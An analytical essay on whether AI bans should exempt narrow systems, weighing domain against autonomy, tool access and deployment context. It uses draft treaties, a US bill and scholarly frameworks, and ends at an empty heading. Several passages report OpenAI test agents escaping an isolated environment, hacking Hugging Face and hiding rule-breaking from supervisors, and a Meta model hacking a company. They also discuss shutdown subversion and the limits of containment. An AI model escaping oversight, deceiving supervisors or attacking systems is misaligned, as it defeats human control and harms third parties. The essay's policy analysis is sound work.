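# Autonomy and tool access in exemptions for narrow AI

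## Why a narrow system can still be autonomous

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2025, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed that governments ban its development. The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

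Other proposals contain more detailed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that caps the computing power used to train a model and restricts research into better AI algorithms. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. The bill remains in committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

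The people behind these proposals do not want to stop all AI. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement of the statement, Hardin (2026) describes the signatories as favouring controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Scher and colleagues would permit application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define ASI partly by human-level performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which excludes a program that only reads X-rays. An exemption is a clause in a ban that permits a class of AI systems the ban would otherwise cover. Drafters usually have in mind narrow AI, meaning systems competent only within one field or task.

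Drafters exempt narrow AI partly to preserve its benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, points out that broad restrictions would forgo benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues list lost capabilities among the drawbacks of their own plan. Each exempted field reduces that loss. Exemptions also reflect drafters' views about where the danger lies. Scher and colleagues' treaty defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A program that only drives a car, even very well, seems far from having that ability.

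Breadth is only part of the concern. Sanders says he fears a machine that could "act independently of human control", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scher and colleagues see the irreversible risk in systems that stop being passive tools. Both worries are about whether a person stays in charge, which depends very little on a system's field of use, since a program limited to chemistry can still run all night unsupervised.

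### Domain, autonomy, tools and context

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate a system's generality by the breadth of its domain, from G.1, mastery of one task such as a single game, through G.2, a closely related set of tasks, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive work. Autonomy is a different property, the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. Tool access means the outside instruments a system can operate, such as robots, a code interpreter, a network or other models. Deployment context is where and under what conditions the system runs, including its users, network, equipment and human checks.

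The word "agent" is less settled. Broadly, it covers any AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition. OpenAI emphasizes autonomy, describing agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently. Anthropic puts much of the emphasis on tools, describing agents as systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy and tool use separately, classing tool use as part of a system's interaction with its environment. A law that exempted "narrow, non-agentic AI" without further definition would leave unclear whether "agentic" refers to autonomy, tool use, or both.

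Each of the four properties can change without the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. To extend their example, suppose the program starts by recommending trades, which the client then places. If the developer connects it to an exchange but requires the client to approve every order, the program gains a tool while its autonomy stays low. Removing the approval step then raises its autonomy without changing its tools. If a bank later offers the program to millions of customers instead of a few hundred, the deployment context changes even though the software is the same. The program's domain is still finance after all these changes. Training a Go program to play chess as well widens its domain, but it still plays on a simulated board under the same supervision.

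The separation is imperfect because internet access can be classed as one of the system's tools or as part of its deployment context. A system can also gain that access by accident. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a recent incident, cited by Sanders's office in support of the bill, in which a misconfigured test gave a Meta model internet access, after which the model hacked another company. On that account, the decisive change was in the test's settings.

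Kasirzadeh and Gabriel account for an agent's tools and context in a measure they call efficacy, which combines how much the agent can alter its environment with how consequential that environment is. On their matrix, a tightly constrained agent that acts directly on the physical world scores E.3, the same as a considerably more powerful agent that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. A modest system with a robot arm may therefore deserve as much attention as a stronger system without one.

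The table sorts four real systems by domain and autonomy.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A spellchecker: it flags a word and the writer decides | Waymo's self-driving car: it drives with no human at the wheel |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5: it handles many subjects, but only when someone prompts it | OpenAI models under test in 2026: they left an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |

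Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate two of these. They put Waymo at G.2 for generality and at the fourth of five steps for autonomy, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 and the second step. They don't rate anything like a spellchecker, but Scher and colleagues mention one as obviously safe software that a definition of AI should exclude, and it fits the empty corner well enough. The placement of the OpenAI models is based on the incident MeriTalk describes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, the most autonomous general system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled in 2025, reached only the third step.

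Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5 are one step apart in these ratings of generality, so "narrow" and "general" are regions of a continuous scale, and a legislator would have to choose where to divide it. Waymo's car is a narrow system, yet it has the most autonomy and the most effect on its surroundings of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile. An exemption based only on domain would treat the car the same way as the spellchecker.

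### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy in five levels by what remains for the user to do. Its illustration uses the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The model can operate a computer, and its tools are screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing. The user and agent share an ordinary computer, and the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

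At level 1 the user is an **operator**, who plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. Feng and colleagues give Microsoft Copilot as an example. At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks and work in parallel. For example, the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. The user can take over the agent's tasks at any time. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, belongs at this level despite its name.

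At level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent now leads the planning and execution over long stretches, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. At level 4, the user is an **approver**. The agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a login page, or reaches an action that needs a sign-off. At level 5, the user is an **observer**. The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures, and the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

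The model, the tools and the computer are identical at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A weak agent can have high autonomy if its job is simple. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of sums without supervision. This agent is the clearest example of the problem with exemptions by field, because it is about as narrow as software gets and yet operates with nobody involved.

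This seems right about what a developer can choose, but it is less secure about what happens afterwards. OpenAI meant its test models to stay in an isolated environment, and they got out. An agent can run at a different level of autonomy from the one its developer intended, and greater capability presumably makes that more likely. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. It also affects the test they propose, which measures the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set score. A more capable agent needs less help, so it will tend to be rated at a higher level. They also suggest that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified inside a closed environment, but OpenAI's closed environment failed to contain its models.

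A legislator would have to change the scale before using it, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. An agent that checks every step with a second agent could therefore be rated at a low level of autonomy even though no person is involved. A ban meant to keep people in control would have to treat that pair of agents as highly autonomous.

### A scale that counts tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy differently, on a scale of six levels. Each level describes both what the system does alone and what is done by its principal, the party that directs it, which is usually a person or group.

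| Level | What the system does alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1, restricted | A single task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | The majority of tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
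| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. Driving consists of a fixed set of tasks (steering, braking, watching the road), so the number of tasks the car performs is a fair measure of how little is left for the driver. AI agents have no such fixed set. A system has to do more kinds of things to move from A.1 to A.2, but that is a gain in generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already measure on a separate scale. An unsupervised calculator, for example, performs a single task, which suggests A.1, but its principal does nothing, which suggests A.5.

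Their own ratings mostly avoid the confusion because, in practice, they look at supervision. AlphaGo can only play the board game Go and is rated G.1. They still give it A.3 for autonomy, above the far more versatile ChatGPT-3.5, because it chooses its moves without oversight and people only start and end the games and deal with technical faults.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at A.1, while A.4 may call for continuous monitoring and a means of override. If a drafter copied their wording into law and it was read literally, a one-task system that nobody watches would be rated A.1 and receive only periodic review. Such a system would benefit twice from being narrow, through the exemption and through its autonomy score. The scale from Feng and colleagues does not depend on the number of tasks, so it is the better measure for an exemption, as long as "user"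 means a person.

### Limits and later changes

Anyone who drafts an exemption for narrow AI has to decide whether to limit autonomy, tool access and deployment context as well as field of use. The calculator and the Waymo car suggest that control can't be judged from field of use alone. But a flat cap on autonomy would be clumsy. If it let cars act only with a driver's approval, it would rule out self-driving cars, which are one of the standard examples of what a ban should permit.

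A cap on autonomy can also do little to reduce risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that does so once its user clicks "approve", and judge the risks to be similar. They also worry that users will lose interest and approve everything. When human review is that minimal, limits on tools and context may reduce risk more than the cap does.

The drafter also has to decide what happens to the exemption when the system changes after approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, memory or reasoning methods can transform an agent even if its underlying model stays the same. They leave open when an agent has changed enough to count as a different one, but they favour regular reappraisal of each deployment. Feng and colleagues take a stricter approach, proposing autonomy certificates that a change of tools or environment can invalidate.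 An exemption based on a system's field has no such trigger. A drug-discovery model is still a drug-discovery model after a company connects it to a robot that makes the compounds, so nobody has to review it again unless the exemption names that change as grounds for recertification.

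## What two draft bans exempt

The treaty by Scher and colleagues and the bill by Sanders and Casar both leave narrow AI legal. The treaty limits the computing power a developer may use for training, restricts research, and then makes exceptions for particular applications. The sponsors' published descriptions of the bill list no exceptions. The bill leaves narrow AI legal mainly because its definition of superintelligence does not cover narrow AI.

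### The treaty's thresholds

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wrote a draft treaty that sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic steps they take, called floating-point operations or FLOP. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and nobody monitors the run. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval from the coalition of states behind the treaty, which also monitors the run. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits training. Two openly available models had already exceeded that limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

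The treaty also bars anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If half of that capacity goes into useful work, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A university chemistry department could train a modest model on its own machines without telling anyone.

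These thresholds don't depend on what a model is for, who supervises it or what it operates, so a small model that controls a furnace falls under the same rules as one that sorts photographs. Size is also an unstable guide to ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train for it without approval. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research into better algorithms. Without exceptions, that restriction could also stop much useful work on narrow systems.

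### Carve-outs sorted by application

Scher and colleagues want the research rules to prevent more capable general models while leaving room for beneficial narrow ones. They promise carve-outs for "safe, application-specific AI activities" and give self-driving cars as the example. In the draft treaty, Article IV(4), on training, allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General deems safe. Article VIII(2), on research, encourages application-specific work, including "robotics for specific tasks".

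Most of these entries name a field of use. One of them, self-driving, is autonomous by design, so the drafters evidently don't regard autonomy alone as a reason to deny an exemption. They may be relying on other law to set limits, because road regulators attach conditions to approval and medical regulators can approve some changes to a device in advance. A robot in a private laboratory may operate without any such approval.

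The exemption's term "application-specific" limits the field in which a system may be used. Its other condition, "safe", could cover almost anything, including how long a system may run unattended and what equipment it may control, but whoever grants the exemption has to decide those questions. Scher and colleagues could have addressed them in the exemption itself. Anthony Aguirre, for instance, would single out systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

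The Director-General's discretion could help or hurt. A cautious Director-General could exempt laboratory robots only where a chemist approves each synthesis, and could withdraw the exemption if the laboratory dropped that step. A lenient one could declare all of chemistry safe. A system would then stay exempt whatever its owner did with it within chemistry.

Safety evaluations are defined by purpose rather than by field, but a good purpose doesn't contain a system any better than a narrow field does. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, happened during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Article IV(4) concerns training, so it would not have permitted the attack. But a drafter who exempts evaluations would now want to specify the network and equipment that the model under test can reach.

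### Why the treaty controls training first

Scher and colleagues focus much more on training than on inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. They argue that because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, governments should halt development before anyone trains such a model. Governments have to control inference as well once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running. They also have to do so once a model can do much of the work of AI development, because the better algorithms it finds would make up for limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues think controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and they hope that acting early will avoid that intrusion and let people keep using the AI they already have.

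They also have a practical reason. In discussing Article VII, which covers chip monitoring, they consider it much easier to check that nobody is training new AI than to check what people do with existing AI. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas a chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is writing instructions for a robot arm or writing a poem. Inspectors would start by checking whether chips are running old models or training new ones. Under the treaty, the coalition would also monitor chips for acceptable uses and develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to make that easier.

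Exemptions that limit a system's autonomy or tools are limiting how it is used. An inspector visiting a data centre would struggle to tell whether a person approves each of a model's actions, because the operator keeps the logs and can falsify them. That is a fair reason to leave such limits out of a treaty between states that don't trust one another, but it applies less to tools, because an inspector can see physical objects such as a furnace, a robot arm or a store of chemicals. If a treaty could add only one condition on exempted systems, a limit on equipment would probably be easier to verify than a limit on autonomy.

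The case for controlling training first also depends on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement holds less well now, partly because "existing" refers to whatever models are around when the treaty takes effect. A treaty that took effect now would leave the world with considerably stronger models than one that took effect in August 2025, including, presumably, the models behind the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that those agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. The damage came from running the models, which is the activity the treaty controls least.

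The attack does not show that today's models can build superintelligence. The sponsors of the American bill assert that models can already "automate research to build smarter AI", in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The release includes no measurements, and the sponsors are campaigning for a ban. Still, Scher and colleagues themselves say that controls on training stop being enough when AI development is automated. If the sponsors are even roughly right, a treaty signed today would need controls on inference from the start.

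Scher and colleagues did expect something like this. They thought their plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, and warned that the technical position could deteriorate with delay. They also noticed early signs of models that improve by computing for longer when they answer, which a cap on training does not limit. But they do not discuss how delay affects their carve-outs. Once inspectors have to police what models do as well as how developers train them, they need to know not just an exempted system's application but also what it can operate and who is watching it.

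### The definition in the Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before its full text was public (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They introduced it on 23 September without a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill is still in committee and faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times.

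The sponsors published the bill's text with their release of 23 September. That release and the one-page summary they issued with the first announcement are their own accounts of the bill and have no statutory force. Neither mentions an exemption for narrow AI, though the bill could still contain one. The two accounts also define superintelligence differently, in ways that affect narrow systems.

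In the summary, Sanders and Casar cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The release covers a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A system as good as a human expert in a third of all fields might meet the summary's definition but would clearly not meet the release's.

The words "or tasks" could matter more. A laboratory system might search the literature, design an experiment, run the equipment, interpret the readings and write up the result. A court could find that such a system covers a broad range of tasks even if it works only in chemistry. The release omits the word "tasks", which makes that reading harder to support. If the bill follows the release, this part of the definition won't cover a system confined to one field, however many tasks it performs there.

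The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. No other wording in either account addresses what a system's owner could turn it into. This wording would be most useful against a narrow product built on a general model. Suppose a company instructs a powerful general model to discuss only battery chemistry. The product looks narrow, but the company can delete the instruction in a minute. A model trained from scratch on crystal structures is much more firmly narrow, because no quick change would teach it law or medicine. An exemption based on field of use needs some way to separate these two products, and "easily be modified" is a reasonable attempt.

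The phrase addresses autonomy and tool access less well. A company that connects its crystal model to a robot arm has easily modified the system, but the model still can't match a person across a broad range of domains. The phrase therefore doesn't cover the modification that worries the critic of narrow exemptions. The release does not repeat the phrase, so its place in the bill is also uncertain.

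Both accounts give a second way to qualify as superintelligence, which does not require breadth. In the summary's wording, it covers a system with sufficient capabilities "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". A system expert only in virology could in principle meet it. The word "execute" also makes tools indirectly relevant. A model with no way to act on the world can plan a disaster but cannot carry one out, so its owner might bring it under the ban by connecting it to a laboratory. It is hard to say whether a court would judge the "capabilities" of the model alone or of the model together with everything it can operate. Either way, the bar is so high that very few systems would meet it.

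### Dangerous capabilities and monitoring

The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The sponsors' release also lists the capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. According to their summary, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of other dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Tom's Guide describes restrictions on systems with dangerous capabilities, which may be milder than a ban.

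Several of these items concern human control. A system in any field that resists shutdown or lies to its supervisors has escaped their control in an important way. But the list describes misconduct, and a system can be autonomous without misconduct. A laboratory controller that runs for a week without supervision, reports honestly and stops when told to shows none of these characteristics. A poker program that bluffs does deceive humans, in the ordinary sense of the word. Read literally, the list would count against the poker program more than the controller, though the bill presumably has definitions to prevent that.

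The weapons item poses a difficulty for scientific AI. A model that predicts which compounds are toxic can help a chemist avoid poisons or look for them. Roll Call reports a test of capability, which such a model might fail as soon as it is finished. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* instead describes a ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, which a developer could satisfy if its customers don't use the model that way. Representative Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken warmly of medical breakthroughs, but a strict capability test could get in the way of some of them.

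According to the summary, the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", including after a company added tools or released a new version. It would also receive plans before development and give final approval before deployment. But the word "frontier" limits this duty to the most advanced systems, and Tom's Guide reports that the rules on advanced models apply only to those that meet certain technical requirements. A narrow system that never met them would be neither checked before deployment nor monitored afterward.

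The department could also order a company to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, as Tom's Guide reports. An order to disconnect reduces a system's tool access without changing its domain. But the order comes only after the system has been connected, and somebody has to tell the department that the system is dangerous. A company that believes its narrow system lies outside the bill has little reason to report connecting it to a robot.

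The company would have to be confident in that belief. Individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate. Under the treaty, a developer can request an exemption and get an answer, but if the bill has no equivalent, the developer has to judge for itself whether its system is narrow enough.

### A materials model with a robot laboratory

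A closed-loop laboratory can run overnight without staff present. For example, a company might train a model only on crystal structures and the results of past experiments. The model predicts which compounds will be stable and picks one to make. Robots weigh, mix and heat the powders, and an X-ray instrument identifies the product. The model then uses the result to adjust its predictions and pick the next compound.

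The company might build it in stages, and the table shows how both texts treat each stage. The treaty entries cover its rules on training, chips and research. The bill entries are based on the sponsors' accounts and the press reports.

| What the company does | Under the treaty | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model with less than 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval | Permitted, since the model knows one domain |
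| Trains a larger version, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods | Permitted, unless the model meets the technical requirements for an advanced system |
| Connects the model to robots | Not a training run, so the thresholds do not apply; Article VIII(2) favours task-specific robotics | Still one domain, so no obvious reason for review |
| Stops asking a chemist to approve each synthesis | Not a training run, so the thresholds do not apply | Still one domain, so no obvious reason for review |
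| Lets the model retrain itself on each night's results | Adds to the total of training FLOP | Might count as modifying its own functions |
| Replaces the model with an existing general one | Permitted as use of existing AI, in a monitored facility if it needs more than 16 H100s | Depends on the general model's capabilities |

Connecting the robots and dismissing the chemist change the laboratory more than anything else in the table. The model goes from giving advice that somebody can ignore to heating chemicals in an empty building. Neither step involves training or widens the domain, so neither meets the triggers in the two texts. A Director-General who had granted the company a carve-out could have made it conditional on the chemist's approval. But a company that trained its model below 10²² FLOP never needed a carve-out and may never have spoken to the Director-General.

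Retraining gets more attention, for reasons mostly unrelated to the robots. The treaty limits total training compute, so on a strict reading the nightly updates add up, and a model that started just below 10²² FLOP would eventually need approval. Under the bill, a model that adjusts itself after every experiment might count as modifying its own functions, but the sponsors probably have in mind AI that builds better AI. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at "recursive self-improvement", in which models create more capable successors without human involvement. A materials model that gets better at predicting crystals is very different. The department could clarify this with a sentence of guidance.

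Scher and colleagues can reasonably defend their indifference to the robots. They wrote the treaty to prevent superintelligence, and they think humanity could probably survive the dangers of AI that remains a tool. If a ban's only purpose is to stop one kind of catastrophe, a drafter can let narrow systems run unattended and leave ordinary accidents, such as a fire in a materials laboratory, to ordinary law.

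That defence is weaker when the company replaces its narrow model with a general one, as in the last row of the table. The treaty lets people keep using models trained before it took effect, even models far above 10²⁴ FLOP. So a company that trains a new crystal model with 10²³ FLOP must obtain approval and accept monitoring, while another company can connect the same robots to a much more capable existing general model without prior approval and with no more supervision. The coalition would monitor the second company's chips if it used enough of them, and might object to the use. The bill handles this case better in principle, because the department would monitor frontier models throughout their lives and could order one disconnected, though it would still have to find out about the robots.

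## Tool AI: exempting systems because they do not act alone

Some writers would permit AI systems that only advise people and leave the acting to them, which they call tools. A model that suggests compounds to a chemist is a tool, but it becomes an agent when it runs a robot laboratory overnight. It would therefore lose its exemption once the company using it stopped asking the chemist, a change that both draft bans would probably miss. An exemption for tools needs a workable definition of a tool, and it has to hold up even though companies have commercial reasons to turn tools into agents.

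### Google Maps and the missing step

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main example, in the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

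Karnofsky illustrates the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to its user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions score well, while the agent carries out the action. He thinks programmers can separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and could do so in a very general AI too. He sees no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, because it would not be trying to maximise anything.

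Tool AI is possible because a programmer can leave out the execution step, but this also makes it easy for another programmer to add that step and convert the tool into a system that acts alone. An exemption based only on the product as sold would not account for this.

Collecting data is a harder case because it is an action. Karnofsky would have the tool recommend what to collect and let people decide. Over time, developers could drop human reviews of steps that experience had shown to work as intended. This is sensible engineering, but even a careful laboratory could end up with no chemist reviewing the work. No single dropped review obviously turns the tool into an agent, so a legislator would have to specify which one ends the exemption.

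Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He doubts that showing people a plan keeps them in charge of it. Suppose a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The people reading the proposal can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the system. The example overstates the problem a little, since a laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells before any patient received it. His point holds better for plans that nobody can test on a small scale first.

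Yudkowsky also disputes Karnofsky's claim that software normally advises people. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook this software because it doesn't consult them. He argues that human advice is usually impractical or adds too little. A law that permitted only tools would therefore ban much harmless software, unless the ban also depended on what the software could do.

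He accepted that routing an AI's plans through a person might make it safer, but wrote that he had not got far in stating precisely what is gained when someone approves a machine's suggestion. A drafter who makes human approval a condition of exemption needs at least a rough idea of what that approval achieves.

### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) focuses more on how tools fit together than on individual tools. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. In his view, agents are one kind of product among many, and progress doesn't depend on them. Services that automate AI research would improve the technology and develop new services without any single machine rewriting itself. Drexler regards human oversight of design work as a source of value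 rather than a hindrance.

This picture suits an exemption granted service by service, because a regulator could examine what a translator or a protein designer does separately. But Drexler expects the services eventually to cover, together, nearly every task at a superintelligent level. A ban that exempted each service because it was narrow could therefore permit a collection with roughly the abilities the ban was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues' treaty has some protection against this, because it restricts research as well as training.

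Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services needs more study. A drafter who likes his model would still need a rule for assessing connected services together.

### Aguirre's three properties

Physics professor Anthony Aguirre offers a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute. He wants governments to prevent both superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, but he uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky does, to include some systems that act by themselves.

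He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy and generality with high intelligence, which he defines as competence at cognitive tasks. Only humans currently combine all three to a high degree, and a machine that did so could replace people outright. People keep some control over a system that lacks one of the three. They can keep a narrow system away from other fields, decline to act on a passive system's advice, or outwit a less intelligent one.

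In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives examples of the systems that worry him least. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, AlphaGo is capable but narrow and easy to control, and a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Systems that combine two of these properties (autonomy, generality and capability) are more useful and riskier, and "will require major efforts to manage". The auction bot is a reason not to put a blanket limit on autonomy, because requiring a person to approve every bid would remove most of the bot's value and make the public very little safer.

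Aguirre notes that pushing hard on one of these properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Self-driving cars are also pushed towards generality. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but he thinks a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough.

For systems that do act, Aguirre demands guarantees that limit the scope of their actions. He defines a guarantee as a probability for some event and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already calculate figures such as the mean time between failures and defend them in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. He hopes AI developers will eventually prove some properties mathematically, such as a person's ability to shut the system down. Programmers can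 already do this for simple properties of quite short programs.

A company with a robot laboratory might guarantee that its furnace will overheat less than once in a million runs. An inspector would have reason to doubt this if it were based on the model's good behaviour in testing, because the model might meet conditions that the tests left out. A thermal fuse that cuts the power whatever the model does would be a better basis, because engineers could estimate its failure rate from long experience with fuses. Some of the most believable guarantees will probably concern equipment, which suggests that the exemption should limit tools even if it doesn't limit the model's autonomy.

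### The risk tiers

An appendix to the essay turns the three properties into five tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case approved by national authorities, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
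| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets further specifications, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the developer did not train the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for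 predicting protein structures, as strong in intelligence but not in generality.

Under Aguirre's definitions, a crystal model that only advises a chemist would fall in RT-1 if it predicted stability as well as an expert. If the same model controlled the robots without supervision, it would also be strong in autonomy and would move to RT-2, even with no change in its field or training. The company would then need an approved safety case and outside auditors.

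The wording about what someone could easily make a system do is broader still. If a technician could connect the model to the robots in an afternoon, the model might belong in RT-2 even while the chemist still approved every synthesis. This closes the gap left by Karnofsky's missing step, but it also means that a company gains little by keeping the chemist. A drafter could soften this by applying a lower tier when the company has made the approval step hard to remove, for example with a physical lock on the equipment.

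The definition of strong intelligence causes more trouble because it compares a narrow system with experts at the system's best task, and a narrow system worth buying will often meet that standard. An auction bot that bids as well as a professional would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence, so it would fall in RT-2 with the robot laboratory. Yet Aguirre gives an auction bot as an example of the least problematic AI, though he presumably has a mediocre one in mind. The harm a system could do still matters more than its skill, and a usable law would need to weigh both.

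Aguirre recognizes that low autonomy isn't enough to justify an exemption either. In a footnote, he suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The danger is that a person will follow its advice. A blanket exemption for tools or for narrow AI would cover that system.

The caps in RT-4 apply however narrow or passive a model is. Aguirre would permit far larger models than Scher and colleagues would, because his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times the level at which they would prohibit training. But he also limits how fast a model can run, to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips. He counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including work done by other models. This is a partial way to assess Drexler's services together, though ten small services could add up to a broad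 system without using much computing power.

### Liability before regulation

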